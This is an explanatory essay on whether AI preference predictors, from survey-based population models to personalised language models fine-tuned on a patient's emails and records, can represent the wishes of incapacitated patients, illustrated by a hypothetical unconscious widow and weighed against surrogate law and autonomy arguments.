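# Can recommendation technology represent a person's own will and preferences?

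## How systems come to speak for a person's wishes

Recommendation technology is software that ranks or selects options for a person, using data about what that person or similar people seem to want. Online shops and video services use it to choose what to show next. Researchers in medical ethics have proposed a more demanding use, in which a preference predictor could inform treatment decisions for someone too ill to make them. A preference predictor is any system that outputs what a particular person would probably choose. This use is still mostly theoretical. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, knew of no working prototype for clinical practice, and Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, cited only first feasibility studies.

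In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old widow is unconscious and on a ventilator after a severe stroke. Within days, her doctors must either perform a tracheostomy, an opening in the windpipe that makes long-term ventilation possible, or withdraw the ventilator and keep her comfortable. She left no written instructions. Her son is sure she would refuse the tracheostomy, because of a remark she made after visiting a friend in a nursing home. Her daughter is just as sure she would want every chance, because she chose to have two courses of chemotherapy. The hospital has a system that holds the widow's medical records, ten years of her emails and her answers to a health questionnaire. The system estimates a 72 per cent probability that she would refuse.

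How much that number should count against either child depends first on the rules that already govern such decisions.

### Who decides, and by what standard

The rules start from capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, people lack capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do any one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision by any means. Capacity is specific to each decision. In its comments on the *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)*, the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for the US states, gives the example of a patient who cannot follow a complex medical choice but may still know that she no longer wants the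 sister she has fallen out with to decide for her. Capacity also comes and goes, so *Admission to intensive care*, a review of decisions about very old patients, recommends repeated assessment.

A patient can also score well on a cognitive test and still lack the capacity to consent to treatment. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) describes a patient on a hospital ward in Lausanne who scored 29 out of 30 on a standard cognitive test but refused investigation of a breast tumour because of delusional beliefs. The psychiatrist judged that this patient lacked capacity. Sixteen other patients scored below the test's cut-off but had capacity.

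The widow plainly lacks capacity, so a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for her. The Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, in force since January 2026, shows how a legal system picks one. If the patient has appointed nobody and has no guardian, authority normally passes down a list that begins with anyone she has informally named, then her spouse, then her adult children and parents as a single class. When members of a class disagree, the doctors must follow the majority. A son and a daughter who disagree are tied, with one vote each. Somebody must then canvass any other available member of the class, and if the tie persists, other state law governs the decision. In its ethics opinion on adults who lack capacity, the American Medical Association advises doctors to consult an ethics committee when a disagreement about treatment cannot be resolved. In this family, the system's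 output arrives after the ordinary procedure has failed to produce an answer.

The usual standard for surrogates is substituted judgment, under which they should decide as the person would have decided with capacity, not as they themselves would like. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, separate two elements in this standard. The first is a counterfactual question about what the patient would choose in these circumstances if she were able to. The second is a normative claim that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. Anyone who accepts the normative claim has a reason to care about whatever improves the answer to the counterfactual question, whether it is a daughter's account, an old letter or a computer's prediction.

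When nobody can tell what the patient would want, surrogates use the best interest standard and choose what would benefit her most. The AMA says they should weigh the pain the intervention involves, its likely benefit, any impairment that may result, and quality of life as the patient experiences it.

People can spare their relatives much of this reconstruction with an advance directive, a document in which a person with capacity sets out how later care decisions should be made. The optional form in the Utah Code, for example, lets people name an agent and mark whether they always want life-sustaining treatment or do not want it if they are unconscious and not expected to wake. The AMA's *Advance Directives* (2022) also covers spoken directives, while German law, as Justizministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Patientenverfügung* explains, requires a written statement by an adult about examinations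 or treatments that are not yet imminent. Advance care planning is the wider process in which a person works out, through conversation, their goals and wishes for future care. The AMA's *Advance Care Planning* (2022) recommends it to everyone, including healthy people.

Funer and Hempeler say these standards normally apply in order. Surrogates first follow the patient's expressed wishes, ideally from a directive or care-planning conversations. If there are none, they infer her presumed wishes from her values, her earlier choices and things she said on related subjects. They turn to best interests only if she never had capacity or left no evidence of her wishes. A predictor's output falls under the second standard because it is an inference about a wish she never stated. The son's evidence is harder to classify. Under the Utah law a health care instruction need not be written down, so if his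 mother told him never to let anyone keep her alive on a machine, that may count as an expressed wish. If she only shuddered at her friend's condition, her reaction is evidence for inferring her presumed wishes.

Not all statutes follow this ladder neatly. In Utah a surrogate must follow the patient's wishes so far as they are "known or reasonably ascertainable", and it is unclear whether running software counts as ascertaining them. In England and Wales the decision is made in the person's best interests, but whoever makes it must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values likely to influence her if she had capacity. A prediction there could at most inform one consideration among several. German law requires the presumed will to be based on concrete indications, and DRZE's *Living will*, a guide from the German reference centre for bioethics, lists previous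 statements, ethical or religious convictions and other personal values. For this widow, an email about her friend's last year might qualify, but a statistic about widows in their seventies looks much less like a concrete indication of her will.

### How often the situation arises

About a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack capacity when key decisions must be made, according to Funer and Hempeler. Most of the underlying studies fit that range. Murphy (2019), in *Mental Capacity for Medical Treatment Decisions in Medical and Surgical Hospital Inpatients*, found incapacity in 27.7 per cent of 300 patients in Ireland, and Fassassi and colleagues found it in 26.7 per cent of 195 patients. Lepping, Stanly and Turner (2015), in *Systematic review on the prevalence of lack of capacity*, pooled 58 studies and found incapacity in 34 per cent of patients in medical settings (confidence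 interval 25 to 44) and 45 per cent in psychiatric settings.

The range is probably too low for the patients who matter most here. Raymont, Bingley and colleagues (2004), in *Prevalence of mental incapacity in medical inpatients and associated risk factors*, recruited 302 consecutive acute admissions. They interviewed 159 and judged that 31 per cent of those lacked capacity, which is within the usual range. But another 72 patients, including those like the widow, were not interviewed because they were unconscious, severely impaired or unable to express a choice. When they are counted, at least 40 per cent of the whole sample lacked capacity, even assuming that everyone who refused to take part or spoke no English had capacity.

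Hospital records would show fewer cases of incapacity than this, because staff often miss them. In Raymont's study, clinical teams had recognised only 12 of the 50 interviewed patients who lacked capacity. In *Decision-making capacity in older medical in-patients*, Gan, Riley and colleagues (2023) studied 892 people on a unit where the average age was about 83. Staff had formally assessed the capacity of just 16 per cent of them, and when they did, they found it lacking 61 per cent of the time. Any rate of incapacity therefore depends heavily on which patients someone chose to assess.

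Incapacity leaves a patient's wishes unknown only when the patient gave no usable guidance, which is common. Funer and Hempeler cite a 2017 study by Yadav and colleagues in which about one in three US adults had completed any kind of advance directive, and they add that directives are often too vague for the decision at hand or do not fit it. Some very ill patients can still speak for themselves, so clinicians could ask them instead of relying on a prediction. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disagreements at the bedside, cites policy statements that at least a quarter of intensive care patients can take part in aspects of their care, and lighter sedation is increasing that number.

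### From data to a predicted choice

Systems have to infer wishes from what people do, say or write, because they cannot observe wishes directly. Each kind of data requires its own assumption.

The most familiar recommendation systems learn from clicks. A video service logs what it showed each user and what the user opened. Its engineers train a model to score every item for each user, so that opened items tend to score higher than ignored ones. The service then shows the items with the highest scores. These scores estimate what the user will click. Engineers may call them preferences, but they measure what the user wants only to the extent that the user clicks on what they want.

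Past choices carry more information about trade-offs, especially if researchers design the choices. In a discrete choice experiment, respondents repeatedly pick between two described options, such as treatments that differ in months of survival and in the risk of permanent dependence on others. The analyst assigns each option a value V = a × months − b × risk, and assumes that the probability of picking option 1 over option 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(V1 − V2)). This probability is 50 per cent when the values are equal and 73 per cent when option 1 leads by one unit. A computer then searches for the a and b that make the recorded answers most probable. If a respondent's b is large relative to her a, the formula predicts that she will give up months of life to avoid dependence, including for combinations of survival and risk that the researchers never showed her. This prediction rests on the assumption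 that she would weigh real treatments as she weighed the imagined ones.

Questionnaires can also supply data for a population predictor, which infers a person's wishes from the choices of people with similar characteristics. Wilkinson and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection should go to intensive care. The system compares her profile with survey answers from thousands of demographically similar people. If 72 per cent of them would refuse, it predicts that she probably would too. The only information it uses about her own history is the characteristics recorded on the form.

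Medical records and private writing are about the individual, but they rarely contain an answer to the question at issue. The widow's file may record that she accepted chemotherapy, and she may complain about hospitals in her emails. Most recent proposals use a language model to infer from such material whether she would refuse a tracheostomy. Funer and Hempeler describe the best-known proposal, by Earp and colleagues, as a model trained on a patient's emails, posts and health records. A system of this type is a personal predictor, which makes inferences from data by or about the individual, usually using a language model.

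A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting them step by step to raise the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that human or automated graders rate highly. Here, "base model" means the resulting general model before anyone adds data about the individual, though engineers often reserve the term for the stage before instruction training. The base model contains nothing about the widow, but it will usually answer a user who asks what a 71-year-old would want after a severe stroke. That answer reflects the model's default values, the leanings it shows when it has no information about what the person wants.

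Prompting is the simpler way to adapt the model to her. An operator places text in front of the question: a summary of her record, some emails, and her questionnaire answers, followed by a request to predict her choice. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so removing the text restores the base model. The method is inexpensive, and a relative can inspect exactly what the operator added. But ten years of emails may exceed what the model can process at once or use well, so a person or a search program has to choose which to include. A selection that includes the nursing-home email and leaves out the cheerful ones about chemotherapy may well change the prediction. A retrieval system only finds and quotes what the person said, without generating an answer.

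In fine-tuning, the developer resumes training the model, now on the widow's writing, and adjusts the weights to make her actual next word more probable. Often the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small added set, which makes a separate version for each patient affordable. The resulting model writes like her, but because it is trained to predict her words, it can learn her jokes and punctuation without learning anything about her attitude to ventilators. Developers can train on her answers to medical scenarios instead, if she gave any. Where there is little data from her, the answers reflect the base model's tendencies, and a reader can't tell from the fluent text which parts are based on her writing.

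### Random error and bias

All of these systems will sometimes be wrong, and an accuracy figure does not show in which direction. Suppose 100 unconscious patients face the same decision, and 50 would accept treatment and 50 would refuse it. Two systems are each 80 per cent accurate. The first makes ten errors each way. If doctors follow it, 50 patients receive treatment, which is the correct total, but ten of them would have refused it and another ten who wanted it go without. The second system's 20 errors are all patients who would have refused but whom it predicts would accept. If doctors follow it, 70 patients receive treatment, including everyone who wanted it and 20 who would have refused.

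The first system shows random error, which can come from an ambiguous email, missing records, or the randomness in how language models generate text. Averaging the answers to repeated queries removes the error caused by that randomness, and better data about the person reduces the rest. The second system shows bias, meaning that its errors go in the same direction for many people. Repeating the query does not remove the bias, and neither does adding more of the kind of data that caused it. A family consulting the system once cannot detect the bias, because it appears only across many patients whose real wishes are known. The risk that predictors will entrench biases already present in healthcare data recurs throughout the literature that Refolo and colleagues reviewed. Personal predictors add another risk, because if the same base model fills the gaps for every patient, its mistakes will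 tend to go in the same direction for all of them.

### Three answers

People disagree about whether a model built this way can represent the widow's own will or only an approximation of it, influenced by its training data, its designers and the people around her. Supporters of prediction hold that respecting her largely means choosing what she would have chosen, so a system that estimates this well should have a role in the decision. Others hold that authority comes from what she herself said or decided, and that technology serves her best by helping people record and retrieve such statements. Advocates of supported decision-making, which means helping a person make and communicate a decision instead of deciding for them, draw on the UN disability convention. They want the effort to go into finding out what she wants now, whenever she can still express a will at all.

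## The case for predicting what the person would choose

Supporters of prediction begin with patients like the widow, whose treatment choice cannot be made on medical grounds alone. Whether years on a ventilator are worth having depends on how she weighs survival against independence, and she can no longer tell anyone. *Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) proposes a population predictor for cases like this, where neither the patient's wishes nor her best clinical interests are clear. If a treatment plainly serves her interests, Rid and Wendler would withhold it only on compelling evidence that she strongly rejected it.

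For unclear cases, the argument for prediction starts from substituted judgment, in which relatives try to choose what the patient would have chosen. Relatives often guess wrong, and at least a third of them suffer emotionally from having to guess. A statistical model might predict the patient's choice more accurately and spare relatives some of that distress.

### From surveys to health records

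The idea is older than today's language models. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, called it a "population-based treatment indicator". Nobody had the data to match a patient with similar people, so they tried a crude rule that ignored personal characteristics. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1 per cent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule predicted choices in hypothetical scenarios about as accurately as relatives did. Shalowitz and colleagues inferred that a model using characteristics such as age and religion would do better.

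That inference is plausible but may not hold. Rid and Wendler acknowledge that in one study they rely on, adding age, education and other characteristics did not improve the predictions. They attribute this to the sample, in which everyone was over 65, about 90 per cent were white and most were healthy.

The bioethicists Rid and Wendler argued for a predictor in 2010 and described how to build one in 2014. They proposed asking a representative sample of adults 110 to 130 questions. About 83 concern the respondent, including age, income, religion, fear of death and contact with incapacitated people. Six ask about general goals, such as prolonging life even at reduced quality. The rest present 10 to 20 scenarios that specify the patient's impairment, the burden of treatment, and the possible outcomes, with the likelihood and duration of each. For instance, an unconscious patient might face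 a gruelling treatment with a good chance of a normal life afterwards, a low chance of six to twelve months in poor condition and a slight chance of death. The alternative would be palliative care and death. Some older questionnaires asked about named procedures, such as gallbladder surgery, without specifying the patient's condition afterwards.

A statistical model would use the answers to estimate how each characteristic affects people's choices. A doctor would then enter the widow's characteristics and prognosis, some of which her children would have to supply. This reintroduces some human error, because a relative describing the patient's faith may describe their own instead. Rid and Wendler also worry that the survey could miss the patients who most need a prediction, because people who avoid thinking about incapacity leave no instructions and may also refuse to take part.

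In *Should Artificial Intelligence Augment Medical Decision Making?*, Lamanna and Byrne (2018) propose an "autonomy algorithm" that would learn from real decisions instead of imagined ones by searching a whole population's health records. Suppose a brain tumour has taken away a patient's speech and a risky operation might restore it. The algorithm would find patients who faced similarly risky surgery but could still communicate, and use their histories and decisions to estimate the probability that this patient would agree. The comparison is imperfect because those patients had not lost the ability that the operation might restore. The algorithm would also use social media data. If people who "like" a right-to-die organisation on Facebook tend to prefer comfort-focused care, then a patient's "like" would raise the estimated probability that she does too. The proposal requires access to everyone's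 records and software that can interpret them, which Lamanna and Byrne admit are strong assumptions.

### A model of one patient

These systems all learn mainly from data about other people. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of the individual patient. It describes S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She wrote no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Even if a population predictor predicted that most young women of her background would refuse it, a personal predictor could use her own writing to predict that she would want it.

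Besides her emails, posts and health records, the developer could use transcripts of conversations with her doctors. It would be better to use material she produced for this purpose, such as her answers to questions about hypothetical treatments or her choices in a discrete choice experiment, perhaps run as a phone game. Her relatives could also answer questions about her. The developer would then fine-tune a language model on all this material. The base model could already have been trained on population surveys, in which case the personal predictor would contain a population predictor.

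Some of these sources matter more than others, so the developer has to weight them. A simple way is to vary the number of epochs, which are complete passes through a set of training text. The developer might run five epochs on the questionnaire answers and one on the emails. But if the widow left 5,000 words of answers and a million words of email, five passes through the answers come to 25,000 words, a fortieth of the email. Many more passes would shift the balance, but the model might memorise her answers instead of generalising from them. Earp and colleagues leave the right number of passes to be found by experiment.

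The finished model should estimate which treatment the widow would choose and how she would want others to make the decision, including how far to involve her family. It should also estimate how strong and certain these preferences are. Instead of only 72 per cent, her result could then show that she might lean towards refusing the tracheostomy but care much more that her children agree.

If this worked, it would help most with unusual people, for whom group averages mislead, and with situations that no survey covered. In 2024 the supporting evidence came from other fields. Language models could predict film ratings and survey answers, and Earp and colleagues admitted that it was "no small leap" from there to life-and-death choices. Starke and Jox, who had been among the proposal's critics, have since built a prototype with colleagues. It uses different machine-learning methods, and its accuracy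 roughly matches typical estimates of relatives' accuracy.

In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) also make the target more precise. They agree with Schwan, another critic, that a predictor should identify the treatment that fits the person's deeper values, even though panic or a morbid fear of needles might lead her to choose something else. This aim is sensible, but it makes the system harder to test, because the usual test compares predictions with the choices people say they would make.

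### What the prediction would be for

Rid and Wendler distinguish three roles for a prediction. As a discussion aid, the 72 per cent would be one more thing for the widow's children to consider, alongside the nursing-home remark and the chemotherapy. As a weak default, it would become the doctors' recommendation, and the doctors would follow it unless the children objected. If it were a strong default, the children would have to do more than object, presumably by offering some evidence about their mother. Rid and Wendler think surrogates would keep their legal right to decide in every case.

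The weak default is awkward when a family is divided, for example when the daughter objects to withdrawing the ventilator and the son does not. If one objection is enough to override the prediction, the prediction has no effect. If both children must object, the prediction settles the disagreement, which is a much bigger role than "weak" suggests.

Some proposals go further. Shalowitz and colleagues raised the possibility of replacing surrogates with predictions, or of letting people choose between the two in their advance directives. Hubbard and Greenblum argue that the algorithm should have sole authority when a patient has not appointed a surrogate. Lamanna and Byrne reject such routine deference because they think the process of deciding is what affirms a person's autonomy. In most contexts, Earp and colleagues would use a personal predictor alongside relatives and clinicians.

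The public seems to support including a predictor in the decision process. In a survey of 1,169 people that Refolo and colleagues describe, 78.9 per cent wanted one included if a car accident left them incapacitated. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, asked 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 were in favour, with the condition given in the paper's subtitle, "Good Idea, but I Should Decide How They Are Used".

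### The complaint against group statistics

Even an accurate population predictor may seem to wrong the patient. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, explains this worry with a puzzle from legal scholarship. A blue bus hits Jane's car. One company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city, but a somewhat reliable witness says this one belonged to the other company. A civil court needs only to find it more likely than not that the first company's bus hit her, and 99 per cent seems well above that standard. Yet most American courts would not find the company liable on such evidence, and most legal scholars think that raising the figure to 99.9 per cent would not help, because they want some evidence about this particular bus.

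Sharadin's medical version involves a patient whose advance directive refuses palliative care in exactly her present circumstances. The hospital gives it anyway, because 99.94 per cent of people with her characteristics would want it. No supporter of prediction proposes this. The patient still seems to have a complaint, but it is surprisingly hard to say what it is. People can be mistaken about their own preferences, so if the percentage is high enough, the hospital is more likely than the directive to give her what she wants. Sharadin sketches one kind of reply that supports her complaint and another that explains it away. He argues only that the answer should be the same in court and in a hospital, so anyone troubled by naked statistics in the first setting should also be troubled by them in the second.

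Much of the force of this case comes from the directive. The widow left no instructions, so using a statistic does not override anything she decided. But part of the complaint still applies, because a figure about women in their seventies would be the same if she had lived a quite different life that produced the same entries on the form.

Personal data should fix this. Her email about the nursing home is evidence about her, just as a second witness's testimony is evidence about the bus. Earp and colleagues add that a person could accept this sort of information as properly related to her own preferences. The improvement is real but partial, because the model still relies on patterns in what other people wrote to get from an email about a friend to a decision about a tracheostomy. Anyone interpreting her remarks would do something similar to some extent, including her daughter, who draws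 on what she knows about people in general. The important question is how much of the estimate comes from the widow's own data. A hospital could get a rough idea by asking the model the same question without her data and seeing how much the answer changes.

Designers must also decide which facts a model should use. In *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, Sharadin (2019) discusses Mr T, an 88-year-old Black man who is dying of cancer, cannot speak and has no family or friends. One of his doctors has read that Black patients tend to want more treatment at the end of life, and wonders whether Mr T would want a feeding tube and a tracheostomy. Sharadin thinks a model should leave out some facts even if they predict well. If preferring football to basketball predicted end-of-life choices, most people would still not want a decision about their life to rest on it.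 They would mind religion less, because it is closer to who they are. He would also exclude an abused woman's belief that she deserves to suffer. People will reasonably disagree about what to exclude and how much weight to give ethnicity relative to religion, so a hospital may have several defensible models that give conflicting predictions for the same patient.

The problem of weights looks less serious than Sharadin suggests, since a statistician can pick the weights that predict best. But predictive accuracy can't determine which inputs are proper, and that question is more pressing for a personal predictor trained on shopping and browsing histories. Sharadin's remedy is to treat the competing models as independent pieces of evidence and give them equal weight. However, models built from the same survey are not independent, because they share its faults.

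### How good is good enough

The best argument for prediction is that the alternatives are flawed too. Without the computer, the widow's doctors are left with two upset children who disagree. Other patients have only a form they signed fifteen years ago, or nobody to speak for them. Earp and colleagues ask critics to judge a predictor against these alternatives, not against perfect knowledge of the patient's mind.

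Earp and colleagues use the comparison to answer Rzepiński and colleagues, who object that a personal predictor reasons by induction and analogy, which can never guarantee the right answer, whereas gene therapies rest on knowledge of molecular causes. They want certainty that a decision fits the patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that very little in medicine meets that standard. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, and no relative can offer certainty either. This reply is right, because a demand for certainty would rule out every form of substituted judgment, including the daughter's.

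Starke and Jox object that a language model cannot understand the personal reasoning behind a preference, and that respecting someone's autonomy requires such understanding. Earp and colleagues answer that it is useful to know whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma with less than a 25 per cent chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They add that families don't usually dismiss a relative who accurately reports what the patient said but can't explain it. They also argue that the model can offer reasons for people to assess, such as an email in which a patient wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. The family can check that the email exists and matches the model's description, but not that the model based its prediction on it, because a language model can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached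 in some other way.

Even if a personal predictor need not be certain, it is still unclear how accurate it should be. In 2024 Earp and colleagues put relatives' accuracy at around chance and concluded that a predictor would only have to be somewhat better. But Shalowitz and colleagues had reported that relatives were right about 68 per cent of the time, so a predictor would have to be more accurate than that argument implies. Ballantyne and Style also consider the burdens of data security, regulation, clinical training and the time people would spend creating their digital twins. Other critics whom Earp and colleagues quote say that a system used to question relatives or settle their disputes should demonstrably outperform those relatives.

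A simple calculation supports those critics. Suppose a yes-or-no choice is otherwise a toss-up, a relative and the system are each right 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they agree, they are right about 84 per cent of the time, so a system no better than the relative can still provide useful confirmation. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the system gives no reason to overrule the relative. For a patient with no family, 70 per cent is clearly better than a coin toss. The accuracy a system needs therefore depends on how it is used. The calculation overstates the system's value whenever relatives supplied its data, because it may then repeat their mistakes.

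Earp and colleagues (2026) concede that their strongest case depends on a significant gain in accuracy, but maintain that a system only as accurate as relatives could still be faster, draw on more recent information and help patients who have nobody to speak for them. They expect each use to be cheap once the system exists, and note that companies are developing the underlying technology anyway. Rid and Wendler had estimated that a population predictor would cost several tens of millions of dollars to develop and at most a few million a year to maintain, compared with about $220 billion of US spending on end-of-life care in 2007. On these figures the country could afford a predictor, but it might not be worth the money. Earp and colleagues say they would welcome a formal cost-benefit analysis.

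Mertes would spend the money on advance directives, which he considers a simpler and more efficient tool. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigning have not persuaded enough people to fill them in. They also cite a review by Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that advance care planning makes care more likely to match patients' goals. This is a fair defense of a predictor that uses data people leave behind anyway. It is much weaker for the versions that would probably work best, because those need healthy people to answer questions about future illness, and most people have not done that for directives. Ballantyne and Style suggest combining the two approaches by having the system draft a directive that the person can correct and approve while she still has capacity.

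### Permission to use the data

Ten years of email contain much that the widow never meant her children or doctors to read. Earp and colleagues answer that privacy includes the right to share one's data. They therefore think people should say in advance whether they want a personal predictor, what data it may use and how much weight its predictions should have. A patient could allow the use of medical records but exclude old social media posts. Developers could also run the model on a local computer, so that no data has to leave the hospital.

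This works for people who plan ahead, but the system is mainly for people who did not. For them, Earp and colleagues list four options: ask a surrogate for consent, use only publicly available information, proceed without consent, or do not proceed. In 2024 they declined to choose among these in general and deferred to existing law and ethical standards, at least at first. The widow's son and daughter would have to decide whether to consent for her, and they might disagree about this too, especially if each could guess what her emails would suggest. Using only public information would avoid reading her emails, but it might leave the system with almost no information about her, since she is 71 and rarely posted online. Processing her emails locally would protect her privacy from outsiders but not from her family.

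### What a prediction does to a family

Relatives may find it hard to disagree with a numerical prediction. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues worry that families facing a painful choice will feel they should go along with an apparently direct answer. Rahimzadeh adds that a surrogate who disagrees may feel a greater burden of proof. Earp and colleagues had themselves warned that language models can sound equally confident whether or not the evidence is good, and suggested that the system should state its uncertainty. That might reduce undue deference, but it could also add to the distress because, as Rid and Wendler point out, a daughter who felt sure of her mother's wishes would learn from a percentage exactly how likely a mistake is.

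In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues say that families already have to justify their views when they disagree with doctors. They propose counselling, and hospital policies that keep people responsible for the decision. They also suggest that support from a prediction might make it easier for an adult child who has always deferred to an authoritarian parent to take charge. A disagreement with the system could also prompt relatives to explain themselves, and might reveal that money or grief was influencing them. Earp and colleagues accept that this could be stressful and say that only testing will show how families react.

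They also say that relatives who don't want to dispute a prediction can decline to consider it, unless the patient is known to have wanted it. This protects grieving families from unwelcome pressure. It also lets self-interested relatives avoid a prediction that might expose them, so the system is least likely to expose the relatives who are most self-interested.

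## The case for relying on what the person said or decided

Buchanan and Brock (1989), in *Deciding for Others*, a philosophical study of decisions for people who lack capacity, describe an advance directive as "performative", meaning that making one is an act and not merely a report of a preference. They call it a mistake to treat a directive as very good evidence of what the patient would choose. A last will works the same way. If a woman leaves her house to her niece, the niece gets it, even if a statistician could show that the woman was probably fonder of her nephew.

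This helps explain why Sharadin's patient complained. Her directive was an instruction, but the hospital treated it as one more data point and overrode it because of a statistic.

Buchanan and Brock use their strongest language for a patient who chooses in person after doctors have informed her. In a passage that Funer and Hempeler quote, they call her choice "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". A directive is a weaker expression of will, because the signer decides years early, about an illness she may never have. Many real directives are weaker still. In *The Maladaptation of Miranda to Advance Directives*, Pope reviewed research on the US Patient Self-Determination Act, which requires that patients be told they can write a directive. He concluded that the preferences in directives completed under the Act usually don't rest on real understanding, because staff merely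 inform patients of their rights, much as police officers do with suspects. A form signed in that way looks much less like an act of will than a letter the widow wrote after a month of thought. The argument therefore supports considered decisions, whether or not they appear in a directive, more than it supports directives themselves.

A directive can also lose authority when the person changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who decides while well that she would not want her life prolonged if she had dementia, but who later develops dementia and enjoys gardening and music. Philosophers disagree about whether her earlier decision or her present interests should govern. The widow is unconscious and has no such new wishes, so a directive from her would not have raised this problem.

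Funer and Hempeler add an argument about evidence. A directive records a preference that the patient actually formed, while a predictor gives only the probability that the patient has a given preference, even if it is highly accurate across many patients. This argument is less secure than the moral one. As Earp and colleagues point out, a directive may be many years old, while a predictor could use data from the patient's last few weeks. Researchers would have to measure whether an old directive is better evidence than recent emails, and the answer may differ between patients. Either way, the directive keeps its authority as long as it covers the situation and the patient never revoked it.

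### Whether a correct prediction respects the patient

Suppose the system is right that the widow would refuse the tracheostomy, and her doctors withdraw the ventilator. Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that this doesn't amount to respecting her autonomy. He gives the example of a doctor who tricks a patient into taking a placebo that has the effect she wants. The doctor has still failed to respect her as someone entitled to decide, so respecting autonomy must involve more than giving people the treatment they prefer. Annoni also doubts that a substitute decision can respect the autonomy of a patient who has lost the capacity to exercise it.

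Huang and Cong (2025), in *Ethical consideration of the limitation of substitute judgement and AI preference predictors*, use another distinction from Buchanan and Brock, between two kinds of value in letting people decide. It is useful because people usually know their own interests best, and it is valuable in itself because taking part in the decision matters. An accurate predictor could provide much of the usefulness, but it can't let the widow take part.

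The same objection applies to human surrogates, such as the patient's daughter. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German doctors, Benzinger and colleagues (2024) argue that anyone who thinks of autonomy as sovereignty, where the patient is informed, weighs the options and decides, should find human surrogates as futile as software. Someone who thinks of autonomy as authenticity, the fit between a decision and the patient's preferences, could welcome a better prediction from either. Annoni accepts that the objection applies to human surrogates and wants to change how doctors justify substituted judgment in general, with or without a computer.

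In *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) reply that they never equated respect for autonomy with satisfying preferences, and that they mean to respect the autonomy a patient used to have. They think respect comes in degrees. A competent patient's current choice has priority, which is why deceiving her with a placebo is wrong. Once she can no longer choose, they keep to the usual order of standards, and they hold that following even inferred values respects her more than relying solely on what other people think is good for her. This reply deals well with the placebo case, because the doctor could have asked the patient he deceived, whereas nobody can ask the widow.

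They are less convincing when they argue that Annoni's standard would rule out ordinary medicine. They take him to require explicit, first-person, actual and specific consent, which they say is missing from accepted practices such as advance directives, broad consent to the storage of tissue for research, repeat prescriptions and emergency treatment of unconscious patients. But a patient who signs a directive, donates tissue or starts a long-term drug has agreed to something, if only in general terms. Emergency treatment is easier to justify by the patient's interests than by her autonomy. In *Autonomy, self-determination and substitute judgement* (2025), Annoni replied to his critics that the patient must have expressed the preference through a specific act of self-determination. An advance directive meets that condition, unlike a preference inferred from emails.

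Both sides would allow the tool, since Annoni thinks it could honour a patient's identity and relieve her surrogates. They differ over how much its output should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the orthodox legal view that respect for autonomy overrides concern for the patient's good. On that view, if following a prediction respects the widow's autonomy, the prediction can outrank her doctors' opinion about what would be best for her. If following it only honours her identity, they may weigh it against her pain and prognosis and decide against it. Earp and colleagues seem right that an inferred preference is a better guide than none. But Annoni seems right that it lacks the authority of a decision, since the system only estimates what the widow would probably have decided.

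In *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, Starke and Jox (2024) defend their demand that someone understand the patient's reasons by arguing that a decision could match her wishes by pure chance. They hold that respect depends on how the decision is reached and who reaches it, and that only another autonomous agent can fully respect autonomy. They are right about chance, since a coin toss that came up "refuse" would do nothing to respect the widow. But if a system arrives at refusal because of her nursing-home email, the match is not pure chance. The system can't respect her, but neither can a letter, and her daughter can still respect her by reading a letter and could presumably do the same with the system's printout.

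Starke and Jox doubt that the daughter would stay in charge. Once a system had proved more accurate than relatives, they argue, surrogates would be neither able nor allowed to disregard it, so in practice its prediction would determine the decision. This forecast could be wrong. Their comparison of prediction with diagnosis is stronger. Doctors can often find out later whether a diagnosis was correct, but after they withdraw the ventilator, nobody will ever learn whether the widow would have agreed, and whoever decided has to live with that. Exhausted relatives may well be tempted to hand the responsibility to a machine.

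### Predictions approved in advance

A prediction can become a person's decision if she sees it while she still has capacity. Ballantyne and Style propose that a predictor fill in a draft directive for her to correct. Diaz Milian and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Beyond presumed autonomy*, suggest an assisted living will, in which the person first consents to the use of a predictor and then confirms that the resulting document fits her values as they develop. They regard handing the decision over to the system completely and without checks as "AI paternalism". Funer and Hempeler would use predictions as prompts for reflection. A program might tell a user what percentage of people like her would choose resuscitation if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30 per cent, and she could then consider whether she agrees.

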